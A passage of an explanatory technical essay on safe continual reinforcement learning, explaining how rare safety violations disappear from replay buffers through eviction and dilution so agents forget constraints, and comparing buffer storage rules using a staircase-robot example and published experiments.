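# Replaying Rare Safety Violations So That Reinforcement Learning Agents Do Not Forget Them

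## Safety constraints, task sequences and replay buffers

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harmful behaviour, and continual reinforcement learning trains agents on one task after another while conditions change. When the two are combined, an agent that has learned to avoid a danger may stop avoiding it after learning a task in which the danger never comes up. One proposed remedy is to store the agent's past violations, or generate artificial ones, and keep training on them. Few researchers have tested this directly on safety constraints, so much of the case for it rests on derivation and on results from related problems.

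The running example in this section is a wheeled service robot that must never drive down a staircase. It first learns to deliver parcels in an office block with an open staircase, then to mop floors in a single-storey warehouse, and then to collect laundry in a hospital with stairs. The warehouse has no stairs, so the robot cannot break the rule there, and nothing it experiences while working there teaches it to avoid them.

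### Reward, cost and the limit

The robot's experience is recorded as a series of transitions, one per step. Each transition contains the state $s$ (position, camera image), the action $a$, the reward $r$, the cost $c$ and the next state $s'$. Cost is separate from reward and is positive when the agent breaks a safety constraint. Here it is 1 on the step that takes the robot over the top stair and 0 on every other step. A transition with positive cost is called a violation. The violation and the few steps that led to it are called hazardous transitions.

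The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it with two expected sums for each policy $\pi$, a policy being the agent's rule for choosing actions:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

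The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent's problem is then

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is a limit that people choose. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Benchmarks often drop the discount and simply add up cost over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish): *CRAX* (2026), a recent test suite, counts a policy as safe when its total per episode stays below 25.

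*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues against enforcing safety by subtracting a penalty from the reward, because a designer cannot tell in advance which penalty matches a given safety requirement. The agent learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. The paper also conjectures that constraints carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the agent is building. If that is right, the staircase rule is worth keeping from job to job even though the reward changes every time.

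The limit applies to an average, so with $d=0.01$ (ignoring the discount), a robot that falls down the stairs once in a hundred deliveries satisfies the constraint. Researchers call such a constraint soft. Ruling out falls entirely requires either $d=0$, which means falls must have zero probability, or a hard rule on individual actions. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, writes the hard rule as $h_t(s,a)\le 0$. When the policy proposes an action that violates this rule, a safety layer substitutes one that satisfies it.

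### A price on cost

Most practical methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by means of a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which works as an adjustable price on cost:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a shortcut past the office staircase saves time worth 2 units of reward per delivery, but sends the robot down the stairs in 5% of deliveries. With a penalty of $\lambda=10$ per fall, the expected penalty for the shortcut is 0.5, so the robot takes it. At $\lambda=50$ the expected penalty is 2.5, so the robot goes the long way round. The two routes are equally good at $\lambda=40$.

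Nobody knows that figure beforehand, so the algorithm searches for it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual update, with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. With $d=0.01$ and $\eta=10$, each round of training on the shortcut raises $\lambda$ by 0.4 and each round on the long route lowers it by 0.1. So $\lambda$ climbs to about 40 and hovers there, and the robot returns to the shortcut in roughly one round out of five. The average cost meets the limit of 0.01, but the robot still occasionally falls down the stairs. Real training is messier, but this oscillation is a known weakness of the update. On the vision-based tasks of the benchmark *HASARD*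 (2025), a method of this type stayed close to its cost limits but did not meet them consistently because the multiplier kept readjusting.

A sequence of tasks makes the price harder to get right. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on eight standard tasks at 25 fixed values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. A price that suits the office may therefore be wrong for the hospital. There is also a consequence of the update rule that requires no experiment: in the warehouse cost is always zero, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per round and gets from 40 to nothing in 400 rounds. The robot would then arrive at the hospital with falls priced at zero. (A designer could avoid this by freezing the multiplier or keeping one per task.)

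### The cost critic

A price is of little use unless the agent can tell which actions lead to cost. That is the job of the cost critic, a network $Q_C(s,a)$ that predicts the total discounted cost that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues with its policy. For each transition in a training batch the algorithm computes a target

$$y = c+\gamma\,Q_C(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the current policy would choose in $s'$, and then moves the network's output for $(s,a)$ towards $y$.

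Suppose a robot is heading for the stairs and $\gamma=0.9$. The step over the edge has $c=1$ and ends the episode, so its target is 1. The step before has no cost of its own, so its target is $0.9\times 1=0.9$, and the target one step earlier is 0.81. The critic has to learn the value of each step before it can set the right target for the one before it. The predicted cost therefore spreads backwards from the fall through the steps that led to it, which is why those steps matter as well as the fall itself. Without the fall in the training data, the critic never receives the target of 1 from which the earlier targets are calculated.

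*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) gives a variant of the target that uses the lowest value of $Q_C$ over all possible next actions instead of the value for the policy's own choice. Such a critic predicts the cost that the robot can no longer avoid, whatever it does. For example, the value one step before the edge is 0 if the robot can still brake there and 0.9 if it cannot.

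The policy learns from the critic's predictions. In TD3-Lagrangian, a baseline in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the policy network maximises the predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the predicted cost, so an error in $Q_C$ directly affects the policy's behaviour. If the predicted cost near the staircase drifts down to zero, the policy sees no penalty for taking the shortcut, however large $\lambda$ is.

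### When the tasks come one after another

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, extend the constrained problem to a sequence. Let $\tau$ be the task in training and $\kappa$ any earlier one. Write $V^{(\kappa)}_\pi(s)$ for the expected discounted reward in task $\kappa$ starting from state $s$, $V^{C,(\kappa)}_\pi(s)$ for the corresponding cost, and $\pi^*_\kappa$ for the best policy found when $\kappa$ was the current task. With a single cost, the definition is

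$$\max_\pi V^{(\tau)}_\pi(s)\quad\text{subject to}$$

$$V^{(\kappa)}_\pi(s)\ \ge\ V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa}(s)-\epsilon\quad\text{for every earlier task }\kappa,$$

$$V^{C,(\kappa)}_\pi(s)\ \le\ d^{(\kappa)}\quad\text{for every earlier task }\kappa\text{ and for }\tau.$$

While the robot learns to mop, its policy must remain one that, back in the office, would deliver parcels almost as well as before and stay within the office's limit on falls. Reward on old tasks may drop by up to a tolerance $\epsilon$, but their safety limits stay the same. Nothing the robot records in the warehouse can show whether it would still meet these conditions in the office, which is the basic reason for storing some information from the office.

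These constraints are soft, meaning that Coursey and colleagues require them to hold on average. They point out that under hard constraints an agent must never forget safety-critical behaviour. They also assume that tasks change abruptly and that the agent knows when they do. Each task may have its own costs and limits, whereas Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods*, had assumed one constraint for the whole sequence. The staircase fits the single-constraint assumption because its rule stays the same throughout and only the opportunity to break it changes.

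Tomashevskiy points out that constraints can go out of date, which is a problem for any definition that carries old constraints forward unchanged. If the hospital polishes its floors and the robot then needs twice the distance to brake, the safety margin it learned earlier is too small, and remembering that margin won't keep the robot safe.

### Replay buffers, and algorithms that do without one

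A replay buffer stores past transitions, from which the algorithm draws its training batches, usually at random. Storage is finite, so a full buffer needs a rule for what to discard. The simplest rule is first in, first out (FIFO), which drops the oldest transition whenever a new one arrives. If the robot records ten transitions per second, a FIFO buffer with room for a million holds about the last 28 hours of driving. Coursey and colleagues stored the past 5 million experiences for one of their comparison methods.

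Whether an algorithm can use such a store depends on how it learns. Off-policy algorithms can train on data that a different policy collected, including earlier versions of the agent's own policy. The critic's target above shows why. The recorded parts of the transition ($s$, $a$, $c$ and $s'$) describe the building and stay true whichever policy was in control, so an old fall down the stairs is still good evidence about the stairs. Only $a'$ depends on the policy, and the algorithm computes it afresh each time. On-policy algorithms estimate how a small change to the current policy would alter its results. They need samples of what the current policy does, because older data would give the estimate for an older policy.

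OpenAI's *Algorithms*, a page of the company's introductory course, describes the choice between on-policy and off-policy methods as a trade-off. On-policy methods use data less efficiently but directly optimise the policy's performance. Off-policy methods reuse old data very efficiently, but a critic that satisfies its update equation well does not guarantee a good policy, and training can be brittle. The page adds that this reuse only works with enough experience from the high-reward parts of the environment. By the same reasoning, a cost critic needs enough experience from the high-cost parts, which a competent agent avoids.

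Two of the most common safe-learning algorithms are on-policy and keep no old data. At each step, constrained policy optimization (CPO) searches for a nearby policy with higher estimated reward and an estimated cost within the limit. Achiam and colleagues chose its formulas so that it would need only samples from the current policy, because evaluating a policy on another policy's data is difficult. Ray and colleagues built the second algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, by adding a cost multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy method that discards each batch after training on it. Both algorithms therefore need a lot of new data. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software package for autonomous driving research, reports that an earlier code base built on them needs tens of millions of interactions.

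Once the robot's office job is over, anything CPO or PPO-Lagrangian retains about staircases is in the network weights and, for PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier. Neither method has a buffer in which to protect a violation. Replaying violations requires either adding a store to an on-policy method and dealing with the mismatch between old and current policies, or starting from an off-policy method. The software library *OmniSafe* (2023) includes Lagrangian versions of three off-policy algorithms, DDPG, TD3 and SAC.

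### Forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of earlier performance, or of earlier constraint satisfaction, after further training. It happens because a neural network uses the same weights for every input. Each training step changes the weights to reduce the error on the current batch, which also shifts the network's output for inputs outside that batch. In the warehouse, every target for the cost critic is zero or close to it. The easiest way to fit these targets may be to lower the critic's predictions everywhere, including at staircases, and no error signal raises them again as long as no batch contains a staircase. The policy network can similarly lose its habit of slowing down near open edges, because losing it brings no penalty while there are no edges.

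Researchers use three main kinds of method to reduce forgetting. Replay mixes stored or generated data from earlier tasks into the current training batches, so that errors on those tasks still contribute to the loss. A second kind penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, without replaying old data; the best-known example is elastic weight consolidation. A third kind adds new parts to the network for new tasks, which leaves the old parts intact but makes the network grow.

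Researchers designed most of these methods to preserve reward, which doesn't guarantee that they preserve a constraint. The parcel robot's highest-reward behaviour in the office might well have included the shortcut. In experiments, Coursey and colleagues found that existing methods generally failed to maintain both safety and earlier performance. They proposed replay buffers that rehearse safety-critical states as one direction for future work.

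## Why violations disappear from the training data

A cost critic keeps its estimate for a staircase only while its training batches continue to include staircase transitions. These transitions can disappear from the batches in two ways. In eviction, the buffer fills up and discards the old violations. In dilution, the buffer still holds them, but it also holds so much safe experience that random draws almost never pick one. More storage prevents eviction but not dilution. The two are easy to confuse because both get worse as the agent gets safer.

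### The arithmetic

Suppose the parcel robot trains in a simulated office for 5 million steps (a little under six days of driving at ten steps per second). It falls down the stairs 5,000 times, at an even rate, and then never again. The algorithm trains on batches of 256 transitions. The table compares three stores: a FIFO buffer with a million slots, a 50,000-slot buffer that uses reservoir sampling, and an archive that keeps everything. Reservoir sampling gives every transition seen so far an equal chance of being in the buffer.

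| Total steps | Falls in FIFO buffer | Falls in 50,000-slot sample, on average | Falls in archive | Falls per batch drawn from archive | Batches with no fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1,000 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.256 | 77% |
| 10 million | 0 | 25 | 5,000 | 0.128 | 88% |
| 50 million | 0 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.026 | 97% |
| 500 million | 0 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.0026 | 99.7% |

The FIFO buffer loses its last fall after a million steps without a new one. The archive keeps every fall, but its batches contain fewer and fewer of them, because the average number of falls in a batch depends on their share of the stored steps. At 5 million steps, that share is 0.1% in both the archive and the small sample. The archive's memory is a hundred times larger, but this adds no falls to the average batch. It does add variety, since the archive has 5,000 different falls to draw on and the sample has 50.

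Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues had already described both problems in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018). A diffusion model (a type of generator) trained on such data can also fail to generate rare hazards.

Unlike eviction, dilution happens by degrees. At 5 million steps, a batch includes a fall once every four or five updates. At 50 million it's one update in 40, and at 500 million one in about 390. Between those batches, the weights change without any correction from the staircase falls. The harm depends on the learning rate and on how strongly the safe data affect the same weights, so we can't calculate from these figures when an agent will forget. With one update per step, falls are drawn about 890,000 times during each doubling of the total number of steps, but those draws are spread over twice as many updates as in the previous doubling.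 The falls never stop contributing to the loss entirely, and a large enough network trained slowly enough might retain what it learned from them.

### Eviction in experiments

The best evidence on the timing of forgetting comes from a parking simulator. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four parking tasks that differed only in the angle of the spaces, with 500,000 steps on each task before the next. PPO's success at the first task, perpendicular parking, collapsed as soon as the second began. The same happened with Drama, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a PPO policy inside it. SAC, with a replay buffer of a million transitions, kept its success rate until about step 1.25 million. The pattern was similar when the researchers reversed the task order.

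Nolle and colleagues suggest that the buffer explains the delay. It held all the perpendicular-parking data until step 1 million and then began to overwrite them. But at step 1.25 million, half of those data remained and made up a quarter of the buffer. The overwritten transitions were the agent's earliest, presumably the ones with the most crashes. A third task had also begun at step 1 million, and interference from it could have produced the same timing. Applying the result to a safety constraint takes a further inference, because the experiment measured successful parking.

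*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) gives a similar diagnosis for a single task. The performance of DQN, an off-policy algorithm with a million-slot buffer, dropped sharply at around 4 million steps. The paper attributes this to the buffer having discarded the experiences that led to failure, so that DQN began to overestimate the value of every action. This is plausible, but the buffer had first filled some 3 million steps before the drop. PPO, which keeps no old data, held a success rate of 0.73 in the same experiment, so losing old data is evidently not enough to make an agent forget when the task stays the same.

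Deleting data on purpose is a more direct test than inferring a cause from the timing. In *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023), researchers put an object into an agent's environment at step 500,000 and removed it at step 1.5 million. They then tested how well the agent's world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, still predicted the object's behaviour. When they cleared the replay buffer as they removed the object, the model's error got much worse. An agent that kept a large buffer was far more resilient. However, clearing a buffer is cruder than ordinary eviction because it removes everything at once, and the object was not a hazard.

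Some designers discard old data deliberately. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a method that trains language models to recover from unsafe reasoning. The method cuts each faulty chain of reasoning at the first unsafe point, stores the beginning, and later has the model continue from there. The buffer is FIFO so that the stored text stays close to what the current model would write. This is a better reason for discarding old material here than for the robot, because the model may no longer produce an old piece of reasoning, while a record of an old fall still describes the stairs accurately. But once the model stops making a particular mistake, examples of it leave the buffer too, and nothing then prevents the mistake from returning.

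### From avoidance back to the hazard

Eviction and dilution both require a long run of steps without violations, which successful training produces. This starts a feedback loop in which learning to avoid a hazard eventually leads the agent back to it, though some premises of this argument are stronger than others.

New violations become scarce once the agent learns to avoid the hazard. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on a version of the video game Pong with one forbidden region. They counted one catastrophic action in every 166 observations early in training, but only about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames, when the agent had learned to avoid such actions. The second figure matches the share of violations in the last row of the table above. Some violations still occur, because most algorithms add some randomness to the agent's actions.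 A robot that still drives past the staircase will occasionally fall down it, but one that has learned to take another corridor will hardly ever do so.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a network to predict whether a four-legged robot is about to fail. As the policy improves, failures become infrequent, the training data drift towards safe samples, and the network may forget failures it had seen before. They therefore keep unsafe transitions in a separate buffer. Risky actions that happened to end well also disappear from the data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a safety critic whose buffer holds only the actions of a cautious policy, one that might never grasp the bag it is supposed to move. In use, the critic has to judge actions it has probably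 never encountered, such as dragging the bag along the table.

Next, the weights drift. Parking tasks learned one after another interfered with each other, but when Nolle and colleagues mixed all four tasks from the start, the same algorithms reached success rates similar to those from training on each task separately. The networks had enough capacity for all four tasks, so they forgot because of what was in the training data at the time.

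The weakest premise is that drift leads back to the hazard, since random errors could just as well make the robot too cautious. But there is reason to expect a bias towards the hazard. The robot keeps avoiding the shortcut if its predicted cost drifts upwards, but takes it if the predicted cost drifts far enough downwards. So the errors that change the robot's behaviour are the ones that make the hazard look safe, and the reward for speed also favours the shortcut.

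At that point the robot falls, new violations enter the buffer, the critic's estimate recovers, and the loop starts again. The violation rate should then oscillate or settle at some low level instead of reaching zero.

*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) reports such an oscillation in Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator. An agent learned to drive fast laps while avoiding a penalty for leaving the track. With an ordinary buffer and uniform sampling, it stayed on the track for several rounds of training, then began to cut corners, then corrected itself, and the cycle repeated. The researchers then reserved 1% of the storage and sampling for stretches in which the car had left the track and returned. In the later part of training, 88.9% of the policies they tested incurred no penalty, compared with 74.7% with the ordinary buffer. The worst run with the reserved storage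 left the track less often than the best run without it, and the best lap times differed by less than 0.2 seconds on average.

This strongly supports the loop as a whole, but it doesn't separate eviction from dilution, because the reserved store both protected the excursions from eviction and raised their share of each batch. The buffer held 10 million steps, and the experiment collected roughly 400 steps every tenth of a second, so a FIFO buffer of that size would turn over in about 42 minutes. The penalty was also part of the reward, with no separate cost signal.

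An older attempt to break the loop was less successful. The agent in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps, and the suspected reason was that crashes had become too rare in the training data. The paper saved the starting state of every episode that ended badly and began some later episodes from those states, which made crashes more frequent during training. The agent's value estimates changed noticeably and it drove more cautiously, but its average reward per episode did not improve. Average reward is not very sensitive to rare crashes, so it is unclear whether the method helped.

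### The Pong experiment of 2017

Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe. In Pong, they counted it as a catastrophe when the paddle went near the bottom of the screen. This does no harm in the normal game, but it is easy to recognize and can be avoided at the last moment. For about the first four hours, a person watched every frame, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalized the agent. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over.

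For comparison, they gave another agent the same penalties but stopped blocking its actions after the period of human oversight. The penalty was larger than any reward the agent could gain in an episode, so causing a catastrophe always left it with a net loss. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but the catastrophe rate seemed to level off above zero.

Two possible reasons were forgetting and the way the algorithm, A3C, chooses actions at random according to probabilities. To tell them apart, the researchers returned to the agent whose catastrophic actions were blocked and counted how many it attempted with learning on or off and with actions chosen randomly or deterministically.

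| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Deterministic | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic | Off | 0 (0) |

When the randomness was removed but learning continued, the rate was more than six times higher. It fell only when learning stopped. The researchers also tracked the probability that the ordinary agent gave to a catastrophic action after it had mastered the game. That probability kept moving between $10^{-9}$, which is about right, and 0.3, which is high enough that the agent would soon try the action again.

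Saunders and colleagues concluded that their results strongly suggest catastrophic forgetting. Continued training was very likely the cause, but it is less certain that the missing violations were, because turning learning off stops every kind of drift, including drift from a learning rate that is too high. A sharper test would leave learning on and put the old violations back into the batches. That test would have been hard to run with A3C, an on-policy algorithm that updates on its latest 20 steps and keeps no replay buffer. The experiment is therefore evidence that avoidance can decay, but not direct evidence of how large a buffer should be.

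Collecting violations takes much longer once the agent rarely attempts them. The classifier needed about 120 labelled catastrophes, which took the human overseer some four hours. The researchers calculated that collecting the same number would have taken 110 days if the agent had already been attempting only one catastrophe per 100,000 observations.

### What a blocked action leaves behind

All the catastrophes in the last table are attempts, because the classifier blocked every one in Pong. The record of a blocked attempt contains the state, the agent's proposed action, a penalty, and a next state that resulted from a different, safe action. It shows what the overseer considered dangerous, but not what the proposed action would have done.

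The same holds for automatic safety layers. The design in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and the executed action, but trains the critic on the executed one. The policy receives a separate penalty for proposing actions that break the filter's rules. If such a filter braked the parcel robot at the top stair, the critic would learn the value of braking there but nothing about driving on. The log would contain no positive cost, so there would be no violation to store unless the designers counted blocked attempts as cost.

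*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) warns that filters may also hide the loss of safe behaviour without preventing it. In Pong, no catastrophes were recorded, even though the network's own probability of causing one varied by more than eight orders of magnitude.

### When the next task has no such hazard

Within a single task, a lapse corrects itself because each fall supplies new training data. But in the warehouse, drift can continue for the entire job without causing a violation, and the first sign of trouble may be an accident on the hospital stairs. If the warehouse job lasts 5 million steps, the table's second row describes the robot's situation when it arrives at the hospital. By then, a FIFO buffer has contained no falls for 4 million steps, and even with a complete archive, 88% of the latest batches contain none.

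In this case, violations stop because the agent no longer has the opportunity to commit them, not because it avoids them, so random exploration cannot produce more.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this case on an actual safety requirement, though only in very small worlds such as Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. They took a policy that was safe on a first task, adapted it to a second task with different dynamics, and checked whether it was still safe on the first. Policies adapted with weight-penalty methods such as elastic weight consolidation suffered catastrophic forgetting of the safety constraints. The researchers attribute this to the penalty being soft, so that a strong enough reward on the new task can override it. Nolle and colleagues found the same weakness in the parking tasks. Without protection, PPO's success rate on earlier tasks fell by an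 average of 0.904 by the end of the sequence. With the best elastic weight consolidation settings they tried, it still fell by 0.764.

Anisimov and colleagues avoid the disappearance of violations by starting from a list of every state in which some action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there. They then keep the network's weights within a region where the policy provably chooses a safe action in each of them. The list comes from a rule that labels unsafe actions, so it doesn't shrink as the agent's behaviour improves. This method works where people can write such a rule and enumerate the states, as they can on a small grid. For a robot that sees through a camera, recorded violations may be the closest available substitute for such a list.

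### Two objections

One could reply that an agent that avoids a hazard does not need to remember it. If the robot always takes the long way round, its critic's predictions about the stairs hardly matter.

This is correct once both the policy and the environment are fixed. The deterministic Pong agent made no attempts at all with learning turned off. But the habit of taking the longer route is stored in network weights, and the critic's errors affect those weights while training continues.

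A second experiment in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* suggests that agents can also forget how to act near a hazard they have learned to avoid. An agent learned to cross an obstacle course with spikes and lava, always starting from the same corner. At intervals, the researchers tested it from a square a few steps away. Agents with ordinary replay, or with prioritized replay (which draws some stored transitions more often than others), learned early on to finish the course from that square but later lost the ability. Agents that also sampled from a protected store of encounters with the spikes kept it. The researchers suspect that the other agents had adapted too closely to routes that avoid the spikes, and so lost their estimates for the squares nearby. They acknowledge that this forgetting may not be serious in a small puzzle, where agents aren't usually expected to cope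 with a new starting point. It matters more for a delivery robot, because people will push it, block its usual corridor or send it to another building.

The other objection is that forgetting is a defect of neural networks and not of reinforcement learning. A tabular agent keeps a separate number for each combination of state and action, and updates it by

$$Q_C(s,a)\leftarrow Q_C(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(y-Q_C(s,a)\big),$$

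where $\alpha$ is the step size and $y$ the target. Only the entry for $(s,a)$ changes. A million steps in the warehouse leave the entry for the office staircase exactly as it was, and the agent could throw away its replay buffer without forgetting the fall.

The forgetting does come from shared weights, but using a tabular agent instead would help less than it seems. The agent would remember its falls perfectly, but its Lagrange multiplier would still drop to zero in the warehouse, so its objective would no longer penalize falling. It would also have to fall on the hospital stairs to learn about them, because they are different states with their own table entries. A neural network can apply what it learned on one staircase to another because the two share weights, but this sharing also lets the warehouse data erase what it learned.

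## Which violations to keep in limited memory

A storage rule determines which transitions to discard when the store is full. Most published rules score each transition and discard the one with the lowest score, so they differ mainly in what the score measures. The choice of rule matters a lot for rare hazards. Over 500 million steps, one of the rules below keeps all 5,000 of the parcel robot's falls, and another has a better than even chance of keeping none.

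Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, compared four rules for choosing which experiences to keep, using agents that learn driving tasks in sequence. The rule determines what stays in a long-term store, and a small FIFO buffer lets the network also train on everything new. Training from the long-term store alone worked acceptably but less well, because a store that has to represent the agent's whole lifetime has little room for recent experiences.

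### Reservoir sampling

De Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control*, describe reservoir sampling in a form that is easy to program. With $B$ slots, it works as follows:

1. Store the first $B$ transitions.
2. When transition number $t$ arrives, with $t>B$, accept it with probability $B/t$ and otherwise throw it away.
3. Put an accepted transition in the place of a stored one, picked uniformly at random.

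Every transition seen so far then has the same chance, $\min(1, B/t)$, of being in the store. To see why, suppose this is true after $t$ transitions. The next arrival displaces any particular stored transition with probability $\frac{B}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{B}=\frac{1}{t+1}$, so the chance that a given transition is still there afterwards is

$$\frac{B}{t}\cdot\frac{t}{t+1}=\frac{B}{t+1}.$$

Isele and Cosgun get the same result by giving each transition a random number on arrival and keeping the $B$ transitions with the highest numbers. They call this rule distribution matching, because the store has approximately the same mix of experience as the agent's whole history.

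Matching the history is a weakness when hazards are rare. If $K$ of the $t$ transitions are falls, a store of $B$ transitions holds $KB/t$ falls on average, and the chance that it holds none is about $e^{-KB/t}$. A fall that has left the store can't return. For the robot's 50,000-slot store, the chance of holding no falls rises from under 1% after 50 million steps to 61% after 500 million.

The problem is even worse for new hazards. Suppose the robot reaches the hospital after 50 million steps and falls down the stairs there once. The long-term store accepts that transition with probability 50,000/50,000,000, or one in a thousand. The small FIFO buffer will keep the fall for a while, but the long-term store will almost certainly never contain it. De Bruin and colleagues also note that the contents of a store that is too small can settle too early and stop reflecting what the policy does.

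### Scoring by surprise, return or exploration

A surprise rule keeps the transitions that the network predicts worst. Isele and Cosgun use the size of the temporal-difference error, the gap between a value network's prediction and its training target. For the cost critic the corresponding score is

$$\big|\,c+\gamma\,Q_C(s',a')-Q_C(s,a)\,\big|.$$

The first time the robot falls, the critic predicts a cost of 0 and the target is 1, so the fall gets a high score. Once the critic predicts the cost correctly, the error is close to 0, and the fall ranks below ordinary corridor transitions with a bit of noise in them, so the store discards it. If the warehouse job later lowers the critic's prediction again, the old fall would have an error near 1, but it is no longer in the store. De Bruin and colleagues warn that a rule based on surprise can overwrite samples from a region that the critic predicts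 well, and that these samples cannot be recovered if the predictions later get worse. They add that sensor and actuator noise causes part of the error, so the rule may also fill the store with noisy samples.

A return rule scores a transition by the absolute value of the discounted reward that followed it. Applied to reward, it would fill the robot's store with successful deliveries. Applied to cost, it scores the fall highest, the steps before it a little lower, and safe driving 0. The store has only 5,000 slots, so the 5,000 falls would fill it and leave no room for the approach steps. The critic would keep learning that going over the edge has a high cost, but the long-term store would hold no transitions that carry that cost back to the moment when the robot could still turn. Isele and Cosgun blame a similar defect for the poor results of their reward rule. It kept only the rewarding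 experiences and ignored the credit assignment problem, which is working out which earlier actions led to the reward.

De Bruin and colleagues propose a third score, the amount of exploration, which measures how far the executed action departed from the one the policy preferred at the time. They are concerned with physical machines, where exploration causes wear and damage and so has to decrease over time, making the early exploratory data hard to replace. This score doesn't change as the critic learns. But if used to select violations, it would catch the falls caused by random actions and miss those where the robot's policy preferred the shortcut, which are arguably more important to remember.

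### Scoring by coverage

Coverage rules try to spread the stored transitions evenly over the states that the agent has visited. In Isele and Cosgun's version, each stored transition has as its score

$$-\,\big|\{\,e_j : \mathrm{dist}(e_i,e_j)<d\,\}\big|,$$

that is, minus the number of other stored transitions within a fixed distance $d$. The transition in the most crowded neighbourhood goes first. A million near-identical steps along the same corridor shrink to a few representatives, while a fall from a loading ramp that the robot visited once has no neighbours and stays.

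This rule favours rare events but ignores how harmful they are. A harmless corner that the robot visited once is as safe from deletion as the ramp. By most measures of distance, stopping five centimetres short of the top stair is also close to rolling over it, so the rule may delete either event. With camera images, even choosing a distance measure is hard. De Bruin and colleagues had used a rule of this type in earlier work and considered it too computationally demanding for anything but small problems. Isele and Cosgun suggest reducing the computation by comparing each transition only with its nearest neighbours or with a random part of the store.

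### The intersection experiments

Isele and Cosgun tested the four rules (surprise, reward, distribution matching and coverage) on a simulated car that had to get through intersections without traffic signals by choosing to go or wait. The five tasks were a right turn, a left turn, a left turn across two lanes, a straight crossing and a crossing of six lanes. The car trained on 10,000 experiences of each task, in a fixed order known to cause forgetting. A trial succeeded if the car got through within the time limit and without a collision.

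With an unlimited buffer, the network resisted forgetting and did better than networks trained on one intersection for the same number of steps. With a FIFO buffer of 1,000 experiences, it forgot earlier intersections. Adding a long-term store that selected experiences by surprise or reward did not prevent this catastrophic forgetting, but selecting them by distribution matching or coverage did. Distribution matching did slightly better than coverage, and it also performed best in a small grid world and in a version of handwritten-digit recognition in which the network saw two digits at a time.

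They attribute the failure of selecting by surprise to the fact that large errors mark what the network has not learned, so transitions with large errors are useful for learning but poor for retention. Keeping the transitions with the smallest errors did not give good results in their exploratory tests either.

On this evidence, reservoir sampling looks like the best default, but the five tasks had equal training time, and matching the history does no harm in that case. Isele and Cosgun therefore ran a second test with 2,000 experiences of the right turn followed by 25,000 of the six-lane crossing. Distribution matching and coverage did about equally well on the crossing. Coverage retained better performance on the right turn because it had kept more right-turn experiences. Distribution matching also gave more variable results there, which the researchers attributed to random sampling.

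Of their tests, this one is closest to the case of rare hazards, but it is still milder. Right turns made up 7.4% of all experience, whereas the robot's falls make up 0.1% at the end of its office training and less every day after that. If a reservoir's performance already drops at 7.4%, we should expect it to drop much further with falls. It is less clear whether coverage would do better with falls. A distance measure easily separates a right turn from a six-lane crossing because the two experiences lie far apart, but a fall and a near miss lie close together.

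### What happens as a controller improves

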